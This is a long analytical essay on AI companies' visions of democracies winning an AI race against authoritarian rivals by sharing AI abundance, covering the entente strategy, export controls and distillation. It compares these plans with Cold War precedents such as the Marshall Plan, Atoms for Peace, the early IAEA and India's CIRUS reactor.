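# AI Abundance and the Victory of Democracies over Authoritarian Rivals: The Developers' Vision and Its Working Parts

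## What the vision claims and the terms it uses

Several leaders of American artificial intelligence (AI) companies argue that the next generations of AI will create great abundance, and that democracies can use this abundance, together with military strength, to prevail over authoritarian governments. They want democratic countries to build very powerful AI first, keep authoritarian rivals behind for as long as possible, and share the resulting prosperity with countries that side with the democracies. They expect the rivals to eventually find it better to join than to keep competing.

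The best-known version of the vision is the "entente strategy" that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed in *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. An entente is an understanding between allied states. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had published a related case for "democratic AI" three months earlier, and both Amodei and Anthropic returned to the subject in 2026. The physicist Max Tegmark, who opposes the idea, describes it as gaining traction among people who work on national security, AI safety and technology in the United States and allied countries.

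Amodei expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, which would mean preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious disease and eliminating most cancer. For poorer countries, he describes a "dream scenario" of 20% annual economic growth, enough to bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per person in 5 to 10 years.

The political argument is about who controls the supply of AI's benefits. In a passage quoted by OODA Loop (2024), Altman warned that authoritarian regimes would closely guard AI's scientific, health and educational benefits to cement their own power. Amodei wants democracies to have these benefits first and then offer them to others on conditions.

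### The argument as a chain of five steps

The argument of the 2024 essay has a clear order, though neither Amodei nor Altman numbers the steps. The following sections cover its parts in turn.

1. Democracies reach powerful AI (roughly, AI that outperforms top human experts in most fields) before authoritarian states do.
2. They keep those states behind, mainly by denying them advanced chips.
3. They offer the benefits of AI to other countries in return for support.
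4. Authoritarian rivals, more and more isolated, accept the democracies' terms or weaken from within.
5. The leading democracies stay free while they do all this.

Reaching powerful AI first matters a great deal only if the lead lasts or can be used decisively while it exists. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks it may last. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he pointed out that each generation of AI can help design the next, so the leader may pull further ahead. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. A lead of some months is worth far less if capabilities level off or spread quickly from one developer to another. Anthropic's own position is more cautious than Amodei's comparison. Its policy paper *2028* (May 2026) rejects the picture of a race with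 a finish line and describes a continuing contest, in which a country with slightly worse models could still gain the advantage by putting them to use faster.

To keep rivals behind, the democracies need control over a scarce input that the rivals cannot make or otherwise obtain. Amodei believes that chips and the machines that make them are that input. This step fails if Chinese firms can make enough good chips at home, smuggle in foreign ones, rent them in data centres abroad, or make up the difference by copying American models. Anthropic holds that smuggling, rented capacity and copying have already kept Chinese developers close to the front, so on its own evidence this step has so far succeeded only in part.

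The offer to other countries depends on an economic condition and a political one. The coalition must have something that others want and that it can withhold. A model that anyone can download for free gives its maker little to bargain with. The other countries must also find the terms acceptable and have no less demanding alternative. Amodei compares his proposal to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered civilian nuclear technology to other states. A country that wanted a reactor then had few suppliers to choose from. In the less favourable of the two futures Anthropic sketches for 2028, Chinese companies sell data centres and "good enough" models across the poorer parts of the world, and the American offer becomes much less attractive.

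Amodei gives two accounts of what happens to the rivals, which rest on different assumptions. In the first, the rival government faces a militarily superior coalition and is missing out on the benefits, so it gives up competing and takes the same deal as everyone else. The rulers of a great power would have to value those benefits above an independent AI capability, trust the coalition to keep its promises after they had given up the means to resist it, and prefer the deal to sabotaging or attacking the coalition while they still could. In the second, authoritarian rule weakens from within. Better health and education reduce support for strongmen, information gets past the censors, and dissidents carry an AI adviser as skilled as Srđa Popović, who helped bring down Slobodan Milošević's government in Serbia.

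That second route requires AI services to reach people whose governments want to block them, and it requires richer, better-informed people to turn towards democracy. Amodei calls the historical link between development and democracy very loose, recalls that American policymakers once expected free trade to liberalise China, and says he sees no strong reason to believe that AI inherently favours democracy. He still thinks AI may come to favour democracy everywhere, provided that democracies already control the most powerful systems, so this step depends on the ones before it.

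The requirement that the leading states stay free is the reason for preferring one winner to another, though it is easy to overlook because none of the other steps depends on it. Amodei ranks the actors whose use of AI worries him by severity, and he puts democracies that are competitive in AI second, directly after the Chinese Communist Party. He does so because AI tools need very few people to operate them, so a government could get around the soldiers and officials who might refuse an unlawful order. The leading states will stay free only if legal limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons survive the pressure of the contest. If those limits give way, the other four steps could all succeed and still leave the world with a dominant power that is no longer democratic in the sense its supporters intended.

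The whole plan is less likely to succeed than any single step in it. If, for illustration, each of the five steps has a four in five chance of holding once the earlier ones have held, the chance that all five hold is about one in three (0.8 to the fifth power). But the plan has some value even if it stops halfway. Amodei says that ideally the entire world would join, but that a smaller coalition would still leave democracies in the best position to contain the regimes outside it. The steps may also reinforce one another. In the better of the two futures Anthropic's paper describes, the lead attracts partners, and the partners enlarge the market and the pool of talent that sustain the lead. If the lead shrank, the same process would work in reverse, which is presumably why the paper treats policy in 2026 as so urgent.

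### The basic terms

The discussion concerns general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, unlike a program that only plays chess or only reads X-rays. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 independent experts, uses the term this way.

Amodei uses the term *powerful AI*, which he prefers to the more common "artificial general intelligence", for a system that does not yet fully exist. He defines it as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can use a computer in every way a remote worker can, and can carry out tasks lasting days or weeks without supervision. Its owner could run millions of copies at once, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed, so Amodei summarizes it as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

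A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by what it can do, without a fixed threshold of size or computing power, so the boundary moves as the technology improves. A model can therefore fall behind the frontier without changing. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, ranked third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September because American companies had released newer models, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

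*Compute* means the chips and computing capacity that developers use to train AI models and run them for customers. A country short of compute may be able to train one excellent model but not to run it for a whole economy or army. Anthropic considers compute the most important ingredient of frontier AI, and argues that talent, data and clever methods are of little use without enough of it.

*Export controls* are government rules that restrict the sale of chips, chipmaking machines or AI models to named countries or buyers. The United States uses them to keep the most advanced chips from China, but they don't cover remote access to chips in data centres outside China. The US government has also restricted AI models. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) describes how, in June 2026, the Commerce Department made Anthropic temporarily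 suspend foreign users' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

*Distillation* means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, so that it gains some of the stronger model's abilities at much lower cost. It is an ordinary technique when a company applies it to its own models. Anthropic uses "distillation attacks" for cases where developers in China open thousands of fraudulent accounts to harvest the answers of American models. It wants legislators to make clear that this is illegal.

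### Who the democracies and the rivals are

The developers seldom list the countries they have in mind. Altman wrote of "the United States and allied nations" (quoted in Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms*) and named Russia and China on the other side. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* reduces this to the United States against Russia and China. Anthropic also refers to the US and its allies. It credits companies in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands with much of the technology behind advanced chips, yet in its favourable scenario for 2028 every frontier developer is American. In these texts, "democracies" comes close to meaning American AI companies and the allied suppliers they depend on.

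The main rival is the Chinese Communist Party. Anthropic cites capability as well as ideology: China is the only country besides the United States with well-funded, highly talented developers trying to reach the frontier of AI, and its government already uses AI to censor speech and monitor ethnic minorities in Xinjiang. Russia appears in Altman's article but plays little part in Anthropic's analysis. Amodei and Anthropic both distinguish the party from the Chinese people, whom they describe as the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression or as a community they respect.

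The case for putting democracies in charge rests on accountability. Anthropic argues that governments which answer to their people face checks on how they use powerful technology. This argument holds only as far as the institutions behind those checks work, and Amodei concedes that some of the safeguards are gradually eroding in some democracies, without saying which. His coalition would not require every member to be a model democracy at the outset. The June 2026 version would begin with "ideologically aligned democracies" and then admit less naturally aligned countries willing to meet its standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression.

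Others dispute the division between democracies and autocracies. The Decoder, a technology news site, reads the June essay as Cold War logic, in which democracies wall themselves off from autocracies through supply chains and export controls. Jordan Ryan called Amodei's case for government power over dangerous models an important argument, but titled his reply *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026). The American order of June 2026 raises a more practical doubt, since "foreign users" includes citizens of allied democracies. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, reverses the roles. He wrote in September 2026 that AI could threaten the country's political and ideological security in the hands of "hostile forces", and ABC News reports that he named Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT when he described how AI could help attackers find and exploit software flaws.

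### Where AI stands in December 2026

The most capable public models come from American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese developers such as Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are some months behind, though observers disagree about how far. The research group Epoch AI puts the average gap since 2023 at seven months, while *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, puts the performance difference at only about 3%. Amodei wrote in 2024 that powerful AI, as he fully defines it, could arrive as early as 2026. By June of this year, he expected it to arrive if the current trend continued for another year or two.

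## The main versions and how they differ

The vision took shape over about four months in 2024, in texts by Leopold Aschenbrenner, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who had all worked at OpenAI. Over the next two years it spread to lobbying papers, a book by a defence contractor and a lunch with heads of government. Everyone involved wants democracies to hold the lead in AI, but they disagree about where that lead comes from, how freely to sell the technology, and whether the Chinese government should survive.

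### Aschenbrenner: win first, then offer a deal

Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. Its chapter "The Free World Must Prevail" bases its argument on superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at nearly every mental task. He expects AI systems to take over AI research once they match human experts. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, superintelligence would follow about a year later. At that pace, a country only a few months behind could have roughly human-level systems while its rival had far better ones. He thinks nuclear weapons would not protect the weaker side, partly because robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile.

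Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call this the "dominance doctrine", the view that the first to build sufficiently advanced AI gains overwhelming power over everyone else. They note that it assumes the winner can keep its own AI under control. Aschenbrenner wants a comfortable lead partly because he takes this control problem seriously. A country a year or two ahead has time to slow down and make its systems safe, but a two-month lead is probably too short.

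He thinks the lead has to be protected. He calls China a formidable adversary and complains that American laboratories guard their secrets so poorly that they are practically handing them over. Once the United States is clearly going to win, he would offer China and other adversaries a share of the peaceful benefits and a guarantee of non-interference in their affairs if they accepted safety rules and stopped trying to build superintelligence themselves. He intends the offer to prevent a last desperate attack on the Western effort. In a later chapter he proposes a tight alliance of democracies to build the technology and a looser arrangement, modelled on Atoms for Peace, that non-democracies could join. Much of what readers now associate with Amodei was therefore already in print by June.

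Amadori and colleagues observe that peaceful endings of this sort depend on the coalition of democracies winning or staying ahead, and that their proponents don't confidently predict it will. These proponents present the plan as something democracies must attempt.

### Altman: build, protect and set the rules

In a July 2024 Washington Post article, Altman describes a choice between AI that the United States and its allies spread widely and AI that authoritarian governments use to entrench themselves. In a line that Ma quotes, he insists that "there is no third option". If authoritarian governments took the lead, he writes, they would force companies to hand over user data, spy on their own citizens in new ways and build cyberweapons to use against other countries. He does not describe a decisive moment or a surrender.

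Axios reported the four things he wanted the United States to get right:

- **Security.** Companies and government should develop defences that stop hackers from stealing training data and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.
- **Infrastructure.** The country should build far more data centres and power plants. Altman credits the early laying of fibre-optic cable with keeping the United States at the centre of the digital revolution for decades.
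- **Commercial diplomacy.** Washington should make clear how it will apply export controls and investment rules abroad, including which chips, training data and code may sit in foreign data centres.
- **Global norms.** The world needs new institutions for AI. His models are the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and ICANN, the body that the US government set up in 1998 to coordinate internet addresses.

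He asked for clarity on export controls but didn't say how strict they should be. His models for global governance also fit awkwardly with the two-sided choice he starts from, since one of them, the IAEA, includes both Russia and China. An AI agency modeled on it would include these rivals too, and he doesn't say in the article whether he wants that.

### Amodei and the missing RAND paper

Amodei's essay of October 2024 combined Aschenbrenner's sequence, in which the lead comes before the deal, with a much fuller picture of the benefits on offer. It also named the plan the "entente strategy". Amodei says in a footnote that this is the title of a forthcoming paper from RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, and that the paper sets out roughly the strategy he describes. Tegmark, in *The Hopium Wars*, attributes the word "entente" to both Amodei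 and RAND, and adds that other supporters privately call the plan "hegemony" or "crush China".

No RAND paper with that title seems to have appeared. The closest published match is *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, December 2024), which urged the United States to work with allies to "secure democratic advantage" in frontier AI. According to the Hoover Institution, one of its four authors, Jason Matheny, is RAND's president, so a connection is plausible, but this doesn't prove that it is the paper Amodei meant. The paper's coalition differs from Amodei's. The Hoover Institution's list of takeaways describes three circles of cooperation: core partners in defence, countries or firms that produce AI, and a wider community worried about the risks. A country could belong to the outermost circle without being a democracy or promising to support one. Amodei thanked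 both Matheny and Cuéllar for comments on his June 2026 essay, so the two groups have stayed in contact.

Amodei added a political purpose to Aschenbrenner's vision. Aschenbrenner would leave the Chinese government alone if it accepted the rules, but Amodei wants democracies strong enough to prevent human rights abuses inside authoritarian countries. He hopes for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union fell. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* quotes his January 2026 essay as going further and urging democratic intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside".

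### From essays to lobbying, 2025 and 2026

OpenAI turned Altman's argument into proposals for legislation and trade rules. In its March 2025 submission to the White House, which was then drafting a national plan for AI, the company sorted countries into three groups. Countries that committed to democratic principles for AI would get the easiest access to American technology. Those with a record of letting chips leak to China would face tighter conditions, and China and a few governments aligned with it would get no access. Countries in the top group had to make a commitment about the use of AI, which is easier than being a democracy. The submission also asked for relief from state AI laws and for freedom to train models on copyrighted material, citing competition with China as a reason for both.

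Alex Karp runs Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and intelligence agencies. In *The Technological Republic* (February 2025), he and Nicholas Zamiska complain that Silicon Valley's best engineers have spent their careers on shopping, advertising and social media, although their industry owes its existence partly to military research. They want a new Manhattan Project to keep the most advanced battlefield AI in the hands of the United States and its allies. Abundance plays little part in this plan for a democratic victory. Karp expects superior weapons to deter rivals and a recovered sense of national purpose to hold Western societies together, so he doesn't need to offer other countries a share of AI's benefits.

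Amodei's essay of June 2026 is the most detailed plan for a coalition. Members would share chips and benefits, defend one another with AI, align their safety rules and cooperate to cushion job losses, while each kept full authority over its own affairs. About a week later, he took the idea to the leaders of the G7, the group of large industrial democracies, at a closed lunch in Évian-les-Bains, France. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) describes the lunch as a joint call by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind for an American-led coalition without China.

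There is little evidence for a joint position. The companies issued no common text, and most of what the press reported about the lunch came from unnamed sources. One of them told CNBC that Amodei proposed cooperation on controlled access to frontier models and on trade in chips and components, with China excluded. According to OpenAI's own briefing, Altman asked for an international forum that would set globally accepted testing standards and serve as "a venue for cooperation among nations". This is close to the IAEA idea of 2024 and does not by itself exclude China. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly agreed that the United States could play a lead role. But PYMNTS notes that the American order against Anthropic's models, issued only days earlier, had increased European and Canadian fears of an American "kill switch".

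Altman returned to his theme in July. Stan (2026) reports in *Sam Altman renews his 'democratic AI' pitch* that he still sees the same two possible futures and has carried the argument into appearances before Congress. By then, Anthropic was openly pressing for tighter chip controls. Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* that in September OpenAI asked the United States to lead an international coalition on AI standards. Washington was meanwhile exploring a hotline with Beijing for AI emergencies. OpenAI has thus kept Altman's language of rival systems, but the institutions it asks for now look more like ordinary international standard-setting.

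### The versions compared

| Version | Who belongs | What is promised | What rivals are denied | What becomes of China | Limits at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | The US and close democratic allies, with a looser outer group | Peaceful benefits and non-interference | Laboratory secrets, model weights and superintelligence itself | It accepts a deal after losing and keeps its government | A sound chain of command over a state-run project |
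| Altman, July 2024 and July 2026 | The US and allied nations | Wide access to AI and its benefits | Stolen weights and data; chips, to an extent left open | Left open | None among the four demands |
| Amodei, October 2024 | Democracies, then countries that support their strategy | A share in the benefits of powerful AI | Chips and chipmaking machines | It gives up competing and takes the common bargain | Ideas for fairer courts and services, but no conditions for members |
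| Karp and Zamiska, February 2025 | The US and its allies | Security for members | The most advanced military AI | Superior weapons deter it | Not a main concern |
| OpenAI submission, March 2025 | Countries committed to democratic principles for AI | American chips and models | All American AI | Barred, with its closest partners | None; asks for fewer state laws |
| Amodei, June 2026 | Democracies first, then any country that meets the standards | Chips, shared benefits and mutual defence | Chips and chipmaking machines | It joins on the coalition's terms or faces containment | Safeguards on surveillance and autonomous weapons |
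| G7 lunch, June 2026 | Countries under American leadership | Controlled access to models; trade in chips | The same, through exclusion | Excluded, according to unnamed sources | None reported |

Limits on the leading states themselves are the least developed part of the early versions. Amodei did not make such limits a condition of membership until 2026.

### Why democracies are ahead

Altman wrote in 2024 that democratic AI is ahead because the American political system has empowered companies, entrepreneurs and academics to research and build. Amodei sees no comparable force working in democracy's favour. He expects AI to improve health and reduce poverty almost by its nature, but thinks it can help both sides of a human conflict. If anything, he worries that it will help autocrats more, through better propaganda and surveillance. He calls the triumph of liberal democracy "not guaranteed,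 perhaps not even likely".

Altman and Amodei could both be right. Altman is talking about how political freedom helps a country develop AI, and Amodei about whether the technology then helps democracy. A country could lead in AI because of its freedoms and then find that the technology helps dictators as much as it helps democracies.

Altman and Amodei differ over the cause of the lead. In June 2026, Amodei described American export controls as a major contributor. Their effect is hard to separate from that of political differences, because the United States had restricted chip sales to China since October 2022, well before Altman wrote. But a purely political explanation fits poorly with the record since then, because Chinese developers work under heavy censorship and are only months behind. Anthropic attributes their progress to copying and to smuggled or rented chips. That may well be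 right, but it would mean the lead depends more on guarding inputs than on free institutions.

Each version's policies depend on how it explains the democracies' lead. If openness produced the lead, openness should sustain it as long as governments let companies build, and the main dangers are slow permits and a shortage of electricity. If the lead depends on who has the chips, a government could approve every power plant and still lose the lead by selling chips to everyone.

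### Whether to withhold the technology or sell it

Amodei's opponents on export policy want the world to run on American technology, and some of them would include China. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, has long argued that sales keep foreign developers dependent on American products and that bans push Chinese firms to build their own. In July 2025 the White House adopted part of this idea with a programme to sell allies and partners the whole American AI stack, from chips and data centres to models and applications. OpenAI's submission that year had also favoured wide sales outside China. The two sides therefore disagree most about selling chips to China, although they also differ on how much to require of other countries.

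Amodei compares AI to nuclear weapons. He thinks policymakers' enthusiasm for exports comes from wrongly comparing it to the internet and telecommunications, where the country whose equipment everyone used gained lasting influence. A virtual country of 100 million geniuses, he writes, could put 10 million to work on military strategy, 10 million on making drones and 10 million on designing weapons. On that view, selling a chip abroad adds a little to another country's military power. He therefore wants existing controls expanded, and he backs two bills then before Congress, MATCH and OVERWATCH, as a first step.

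The case for chip export controls depends largely on timing. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes Amodei's view that China is several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity, and that the critical period for building powerful AI probably falls in those years. If he is right about both, chips sold to China now give it computing capacity it could not otherwise have during that period. If powerful AI takes twenty years, or if China's own factories catch up in three, the controls achieve little and deprive American firms of a large market. Someone who expects slow progress can reasonably side with Huang without caring any less about democracy.

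OpenAI and Anthropic also disagree over domestic regulation. Amodei wants the government to be able to block the release of a dangerous model. *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October that Altman thinks the benefits justify accepting some harm, and that he said a gap with Anthropic on regulation remained.

### The charge of self-interest

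All of these men stand to gain from policies they recommend. Chip controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, faster approval of power plants helps OpenAI, and a larger budget for military software helps Palantir. Aschenbrenner later founded an investment fund that bets on AI. A writer in Current Affairs attributes the rush to the pursuit of a vast fortune and a "childlike, Manichean view of the world" in which democracies must fight autocracies. Scott (2026), in *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, extends the complaint to the industry's internal quarrels, arguing that two seemingly contradictory open letters point toward the same future. Michael Froman, interviewing Amodei for the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, told him that a cynic would call Anthropic's talk of a mission "all marketing".

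Amodei had anticipated the suspicion at the start of his 2024 essay, where he explains that he had said little about AI's benefits partly because companies that praise their own technology sound like propagandists. He also thinks too much "talking your book", or promoting what one has invested in, is bad for the soul. He can point to proposals that would cost Anthropic money, such as mandatory outside testing and taxes on AI companies to support people who lose their jobs. He writes that powerful AI cannot safely be left entirely to companies or to governments. Altman has voiced a similar worry about a few powerful companies controlling AI, according to TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'*.

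These replies have some merit, but they don't cover every proposal. Mandatory testing would be a real burden for Anthropic, though it might burden a smaller competitor more, and chip controls burden Anthropic little. This doesn't make the case for the controls wrong, but it is a reason to look for outside evidence wherever a company is the main source of evidence for a policy it supports, as Anthropic is when it reports how much Chinese developers have copied from its models.

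## Cold War precedents: prosperity as an argument against a rival system

The idea that prosperity can defeat a rival political system predates AI. Throughout the Cold War, American officials argued that capitalism could feed, house and equip people better than communism, and they paid for programmes meant to prove it. Soviet leaders claimed the opposite and set dates for overtaking the United States. Amodei models his plan for sharing AI on Atoms for Peace, an American programme from that period, and hopes for an ending like that of 1991, when the Soviet Union collapsed.

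### The Marshall Plan and Point Four

After the Second World War, American officials feared that hungry Western Europeans would turn to communism. Communists served in the governments of France and Italy until May 1947. The next month, Secretary of State George Marshall offered Europe help to rebuild, and between 1948 and 1952 the United States supplied about $13 billion, mostly as grants. In return, European governments had to plan their recovery together, stabilise their currencies and lower the trade barriers between them.

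Marshall's offer of aid included the Soviet Union. Its foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, came to Paris to discuss the terms but walked out, and Stalin then forced Czechoslovakia to withdraw its acceptance. Joining would have exposed Soviet economic planning to outsiders and drawn Eastern Europe into trade with the West. Stalin apparently cared more about control than about the money. This precedent weakens the expectation that a rival government will settle for a share of AI's benefits.

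In *The Politics of Productivity* (1977), the historian Charles Maier argued that the American planners behind the Marshall Plan wanted to turn political quarrels over wages and ownership into technical questions about how to produce more. Workers and employers who fought over their shares of income could both gain if total income grew. The United States paid for European managers and trade unionists to tour American factories and see how this worked.

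Western Europe recovered quickly, but the economists Bradford De Long and Barry Eichengreen concluded in the early 1990s that the aid was too small to explain much of the growth. They gave more credit to the conditions attached to it, which pushed governments towards freer markets and stable prices. The political effect is also uncertain. Before Italy's election of April 1948, Marshall warned that aid would stop if the communists won, and they lost. Yet the Italian Communist Party's share of the vote rose from 23% in 1953 to 34% in 1976, through the fastest period of growth in the country's history. Prosperity may have helped keep Italy's democratic parties in office, but it didn't win over communist voters.

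President Harry Truman extended the idea to poorer countries in his inaugural address of January 1949. His fourth point, which gave the Point Four programme its name, was to share American scientific and industrial knowledge with "underdeveloped areas", where he thought poverty made people receptive to communism. The programme sent experts in farming, health and engineering, and trained local people to take over from them. Congress provided only about $35 million for the first year, probably too little to show up in any country's national income.

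At first the United States asked for little in return for its aid. Then the Mutual Security Act of 1951 tied much of that aid to a promise to help defend the "free world". Indonesia's foreign minister secretly signed such a promise in January 1952, and the cabinet fell when the news got out. Many Indonesians wanted the aid but didn't want to take a side in the Cold War.

### Atoms for Peace

Atoms for Peace came after two other nuclear policies had failed. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have created an international authority over nuclear energy, with inspections and penalties, but it insisted on keeping its own bombs until the system worked. Soviet officials wanted the bombs destroyed first and saw the plan as a way to preserve an American advantage. Congress then made the whole American nuclear programme secret and effectively banned exports. Secrecy failed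 too, since the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949 and a thermonuclear device in August 1953.

Four months later, on 8 December, President Dwight Eisenhower admitted to the United Nations that the American monopoly was over and that the knowledge would spread to other countries, "possibly all others" (*Atoms for Peace Speech*, 1953, published by the IAEA). He proposed that the nuclear powers each give uranium and other fissionable material, which can sustain a chain reaction, to a new international agency. The agency would store it safely and distribute it for medicine, farming and especially electricity for "the power-starved areas of the world". Each gift would also leave a little less material for weapons.

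Eisenhower said the Soviet Union had to take part. He didn't ask it to change its political system or disarm first, and he thought the pool of nuclear material could start small, without the worldwide inspections over which earlier talks had failed. In this respect the original Atoms for Peace was more generous to the main rival than the entente strategy, under which China would have to give up competing before sharing in the benefits.

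Eisenhower also had competitive motives. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Effects of Atoms for Peace*, his officials expected Moscow to start offering other countries nuclear help soon, and feared it would score a great propaganda victory in the developing world. Meanwhile, the American stockpile grew from 1,005 nuclear weapons to more than 20,000 during his eight years in office.

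The promised abundance was mostly a forecast. Eisenhower told the United Nations that the capability for peaceful nuclear power was "here today", but nobody in the United States had yet built a civilian nuclear power plant, as the historian Jacob Darwin Hamblin points out in an interview about *The Wretched Atom* (2023). American officials thought that competitive nuclear electricity was a decade or more away. In September 1954 Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, nevertheless predicted electricity "too cheap to meter", an end to great famines, and much longer lives as medicine conquered disease and explained ageing. Amodei's list of what AI may do is very similar, except for the electricity.

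Hamblin calls this the "cornucopian" promise, after the horn of plenty. He argues that it began as American propaganda and that other governments then adopted it because they wanted energy independence, a modern economy or cover for a bomb programme.

The common pool of nuclear material never came into being. In August 1954 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles called the latest Soviet reply 99 per cent negative, according to a newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past. Eisenhower kept the name "Atoms for Peace" anyway, and Idaho National Laboratory's *Proving the Principle* describes how it became a label for nuclear commerce. Also in August 1954, Congress allowed American companies to export nuclear technology to countries that promised not to use it for weapons. From March 1955 the United States also gave "free world" countries limited amounts of nuclear material and generous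 help with reactors.

The United States signed cooperation agreements with more than two dozen countries, trained their scientists at Argonne Laboratory near Chicago, and declassified hundreds of reports. Nearly two million people saw an American nuclear exhibit at a trade fair in New Delhi in 1955. The American offer to share nuclear technology had at first treated the Soviet Union as an essential partner, but it became a way to compete with the Soviets.

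American rules for countries that received a reactor or its fuel were fairly strict on paper, but the Arms Control Association recounts that American officials enforced them weakly and that other suppliers asked for even less. A recipient would "ordinarily" have to return the used fuel to American plants for processing, keep accounts of its nuclear material, admit inspectors and later accept international safeguards, which are outside checks that nobody has diverted material to weapons.

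### An agency that included the rival

The Soviet Union rejected the pool but joined the IAEA. American and Soviet diplomats drafted much of the agency's statute together during a tense phase of the Cold War, and the University of Vienna's *The IAEA's Early History* calls this collaboration remarkable. Eighty-one countries approved the text in October 1956, and the agency was established on 29 July 1957. Its statute requires it to spread the peaceful uses of nuclear energy and to ensure, as far as it can, that its own assistance serves no military purpose.

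Developing countries worried that safeguards would divide the world into atomic "haves" and "have-nots", since the nuclear powers would inspect others without opening their own weapons plants. India and the Soviet bloc fought the proposed system together at the agency's 1960 conference. They lost by more than two to one and were expected to keep resisting, according to a memorandum from Lay to the American National Security Council. The first inspection took place in 1962 at a small reactor in Norway, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation. That was more than eight years after the speech, and the United States had been exporting for most of that time.

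### India's reactor and India's bomb

In 1955 Canada agreed to build a 40-megawatt research reactor for India. The United States supplied half of the first uranium fuel and the heavy water that lets such a reactor run on natural uranium, so the reactor became known as CIRUS, for Canada-India Reactor, US. India promised to use the reactor and its products only for peaceful purposes (Carnegie Endowment, 2006). But a reactor of this type also turns some of its uranium into plutonium, and a country that can chemically separate the plutonium from the used fuel can make a bomb with it.

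American officials knew that nuclear help could spread weapons. In September 1955 the physicist Isidor Rabi, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission's main advisory committee, warned that without effective international controls "even a country like India" would go into the weapons business once it had plutonium. The United States still offered India help because it feared that the Soviet Union and China would draw India closer to them. When it offered a standard research reactor, Homi Bhabha, who ran India's nuclear programme, asked instead for a power reactor without the usual safeguards. He considered the safeguards an insult to India's peaceful intentions. The Americans refused to drop them, but they didn't suspect him of wanting a bomb.

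India tested a nuclear device on 18 May 1974, using plutonium from CIRUS. The test surprised Washington. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) attributes this partly to the low priority President Richard Nixon's White House gave the subject. India called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". There was a thin legal argument for this description, because engineers of the time did discuss using nuclear blasts for digging and mining.

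In *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (1974), a cable written on the day of the test, State Department official David Schneider reviewed the agreement. The United States had told India in 1970 that it would not accept explosives made with CIRUS plutonium as a peaceful use, but India had never agreed. Schneider also reviewed Indian leaders' public statements on nuclear policy and found "no dissimulation". The suppliers had relied on the words "peaceful purposes" but did not try to settle their meaning until India already had the reactor.

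Canada cut off fuel and equipment after the test, and India lost much of the foreign help its civilian programme had depended on. The Soviet Union then filled part of the gap left by Canada. By then the United States had given India more than $93 million in Atoms for Peace loans and grants, most of it for a power station at Tarapur, but had received little political support in return. India stayed out of the American camp, voted with Moscow on safeguards and signed a friendship treaty with the Soviet Union in 1971.

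### Whether civilian help spread nuclear weapons

India is only one case, so it can't show how often civilian help led to weapons. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann studied more than 2,000 nuclear cooperation agreements that countries signed between 1950 and 2000. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), he found that countries receiving civilian help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to finish them, especially if they also faced security threats. Help makes a bomb cheaper to build, so a government that feels threatened is more willing to try. He found that even training scientists raised the risk, and concluded that no assistance is "proliferation-proof".

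Nicholas Miller reached a more reassuring result in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), which covered only power reactors. Between 1954 and 2000, a country with a power reactor running or under construction had a 0.51% chance per year of starting a weapons programme, against 0.20% for other countries. This seems to support Fuhrmann, but countries that build reactors also tend to be richer and more industrial. After Miller allowed for that, their odds were only about 40% higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven.

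He then looked at countries that were already trying to get the bomb. Four of the nine with nuclear energy programmes succeeded (44%), as did three of the eight without (37.5%). There are so few cases that counting North Korea as having had an energy programme would change the figures to 50% and 28.5%.

Miller argues that nuclear energy makes a country easier to watch and to punish. Intelligence agencies can track foreign suppliers and visible construction sites. In the assessments he examined, American agencies underestimated a country's weapons programme about 15% of the time when it also had an energy programme, and about 52% of the time when it didn't. They also exaggerated more in countries with energy programmes, so their alarm was often excessive.

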